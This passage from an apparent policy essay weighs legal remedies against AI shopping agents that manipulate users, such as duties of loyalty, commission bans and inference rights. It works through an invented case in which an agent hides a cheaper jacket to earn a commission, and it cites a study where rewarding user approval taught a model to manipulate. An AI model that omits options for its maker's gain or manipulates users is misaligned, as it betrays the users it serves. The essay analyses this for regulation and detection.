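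A lawyer may not secretly take money from the other side. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed similar duties for companies that hold people's personal data, and Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued for a general duty of loyalty. Under this duty, the maker of a personal agent would have to put the user's interests ahead of its own. The agent could not recommend a hotel to earn a commission or tell a cinema the most its user would pay for a ticket.

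Unlike the ban in Article 5, a duty of loyalty could cover small losses, because a breach would not depend on how much the user lost. People also ordinarily expect loyalty from someone who acts for them. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied to Balkin that the directors of a company funded by advertising would owe conflicting duties to users and shareholders. This conflict is serious for any company that sells access to its users, but less so for one that earns money only from subscriptions.

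Courts would also struggle to decide what loyalty requires when people's wants change. The assistant that soothed Alice's worries about her health may have seemed perfectly loyal to her. A duty of loyalty would therefore work better against hidden payments than against shifts in what people want. Training assistants to limit how many options people lose might do more against those shifts.

Lawmakers could also ban the payments themselves. In 2013 Britain stopped financial advisers from taking commission on the investments they recommended. Under a similar rule for AI agents, regulators would not have to prove that a payment had influenced a particular recommendation. But the rule would also remove money that might otherwise fund free versions, so people who couldn't afford a subscription might have to do without an agent. It also would not stop a company from favouring its own products.

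### Seeing and deleting inferences

European law gives people the right to see personal data about them and, in many cases, to have it deleted. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that a company must also disclose its inferences about a consumer on request. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) explored what people might do with such a right. They built a tool that shows ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their past conversations and which messages led to each inference. If someone asked for help with a sick-leave note, for example, the tool might infer that they feel pressure to work while ill.

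Eighteen regular users judged 215 such inferences about themselves. On average, they felt more curiosity than distress, though most found at least one inference uncomfortable. Some inferences were wrong or distorted, and some users wanted to correct or remove them. Other inferences were correct but were things the user didn't want the system to know. Some users accepted an accurate inference but wanted to limit who could use it. Users were generally comfortable with the chatbot's company using their inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers and other companies' apps using them.

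The study is small, and people who are willing to share their chat history with researchers may be unusually relaxed about privacy. Still, it suggests that people may care as much about controlling who receives an inference as about deletion. In the cinema ticket example, such a control could stop an agent from passing on its user's price limit.

Deleting an inference protects users less than it seems to. Monteiro and colleagues distinguish memory, which holds facts taken from what a user wrote, from inference, which draws conclusions the user never stated. If the facts remain, a model can draw the same conclusion again in seconds. It may also infer an intention during a conversation and act on it without storing anything the user could later inspect.

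### Keeping psychology out of training

The law professor Martin Skladany would intervene much earlier, by legally limiting what companies may use to train AI models. Skladany (2025), in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, proposes these limits under the name "datarails". He would exclude neuroscience and research on behavioural economics, including work on loss aversion, anchoring and how the presentation of options affects people's choices. He argues that companies can't expect to block every harmful output, so they should keep the most dangerous knowledge out of the model.

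This might make it harder to get a model to write a manipulation plan based on the latest research. But novels, sales scripts and arguments between couples contain many examples of manipulation. Models can also learn to manipulate by trial and error, as Williams and colleagues found when they rewarded a model for users' approval. Knowing the research may also matter little, since a list of psychological tactics did not make manipulation more effective in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues.

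Excluding the research would also make models less helpful. Without information about anchoring, a model could not warn a user that a shop had inflated the "original" price to make a discount look better. It would be less useful to someone trying to stop procrastinating, and doctors and researchers would lose a helpful tool. The proposal therefore seems likely to block more help than manipulation.

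### An agent that leaves things out

In an invented example, a user asks an agent for a waterproof jacket. The agent shows three, at €75, €79 and €85, from shops that pay its maker a commission. It leaves out an equally good €60 jacket from a shop that pays no commission. The agent describes the three jackets accurately, and the user happily buys the €75 one, spending €15 more than necessary.

| Safeguard | How it applies to the jacket |
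|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation | The omission may impair an informed decision, but €15 is not significant harm |
| EU ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | Doesn't apply, unless the agent targets a protected weakness and causes significant harm |
| State laws on companions | Don't apply to an ordinary shopping agent |
| New York's notice on personal prices | Doesn't apply, because each shop charges everyone the same |
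| Duty of loyalty | Forbids the omission if the commission was the reason for it |
| Right to see and delete inferences | Little help, because the agent needs no personal data to leave out a shop |
| Limits on training data | No help, because leaving out a shop takes no knowledge of psychology |

Older European consumer law may fit this case better than the AI Act. It bans misleading commercial practices, including some omissions, without requiring significant harm. The European Commission notes that regulators need only show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision, and that accurate information can mislead if a seller presents it in a distorting way. Sellers must also disclose payments for a higher place in search results, though a court might have to decide whether an agent's shortlist counts.

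All of these rules depend on someone detecting the omission. The user could find the €60 jacket with an ordinary search, but that wouldn't show why the agent left it out. The shop might have blocked the agent, run out of stock or had poor reviews. Most users would also have no reason to search, since they use an agent to avoid searching.

A researcher could set up test accounts and send the same request many times. Suppose shops that pay commission appear in 60% of the shortlists and similar shops that don't pay appear in 40%. With 200 separate shortlists for each kind of shop, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 10 percentage points, so a gap of 20 would be strong evidence that the two kinds appear at different rates. Detecting a gap of two points would take about 5,000 shortlists for each kind, and the company might well block so many test accounts. The researcher also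 couldn't be sure that commissions caused the gap, because shops that pay them may deliver faster. And new accounts might not receive the same treatment as a user whose agent has years of data about them.

The shop that the agent leaves out could run a better experiment by offering commission on a random half of its jackets and seeing which ones the agent recommends. If the agent recommends the jackets with a commission far more often than the rest, the payment is almost certainly the cause. But the shop would also have learned that paying works, so it might prefer to keep paying and say nothing.

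Only the agent's maker can find out what happened to a particular user. The maker can check which jackets the software found, which it removed and why. It can also repeat the request with all information about commissions hidden and see whether the €60 jacket reappears. If another AI model draws up the shortlist, that model's explanation of its choices would be weaker evidence than this test.

A regulator could order the company to run that test. 高 reports that the AI Office can now demand technical documents and, if necessary, access to a general-purpose model. But the rule that favours paying shops might be in separate software that picks the jackets before the model receives them, so the regulator could miss it by inspecting only the model. The regulator would need records of every option the software evaluated, which the company may not have kept. The law would have to require agents'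 makers to keep these records and to protect them carefully, because a full record of what people looked for and rejected would reveal a great deal about their intentions.
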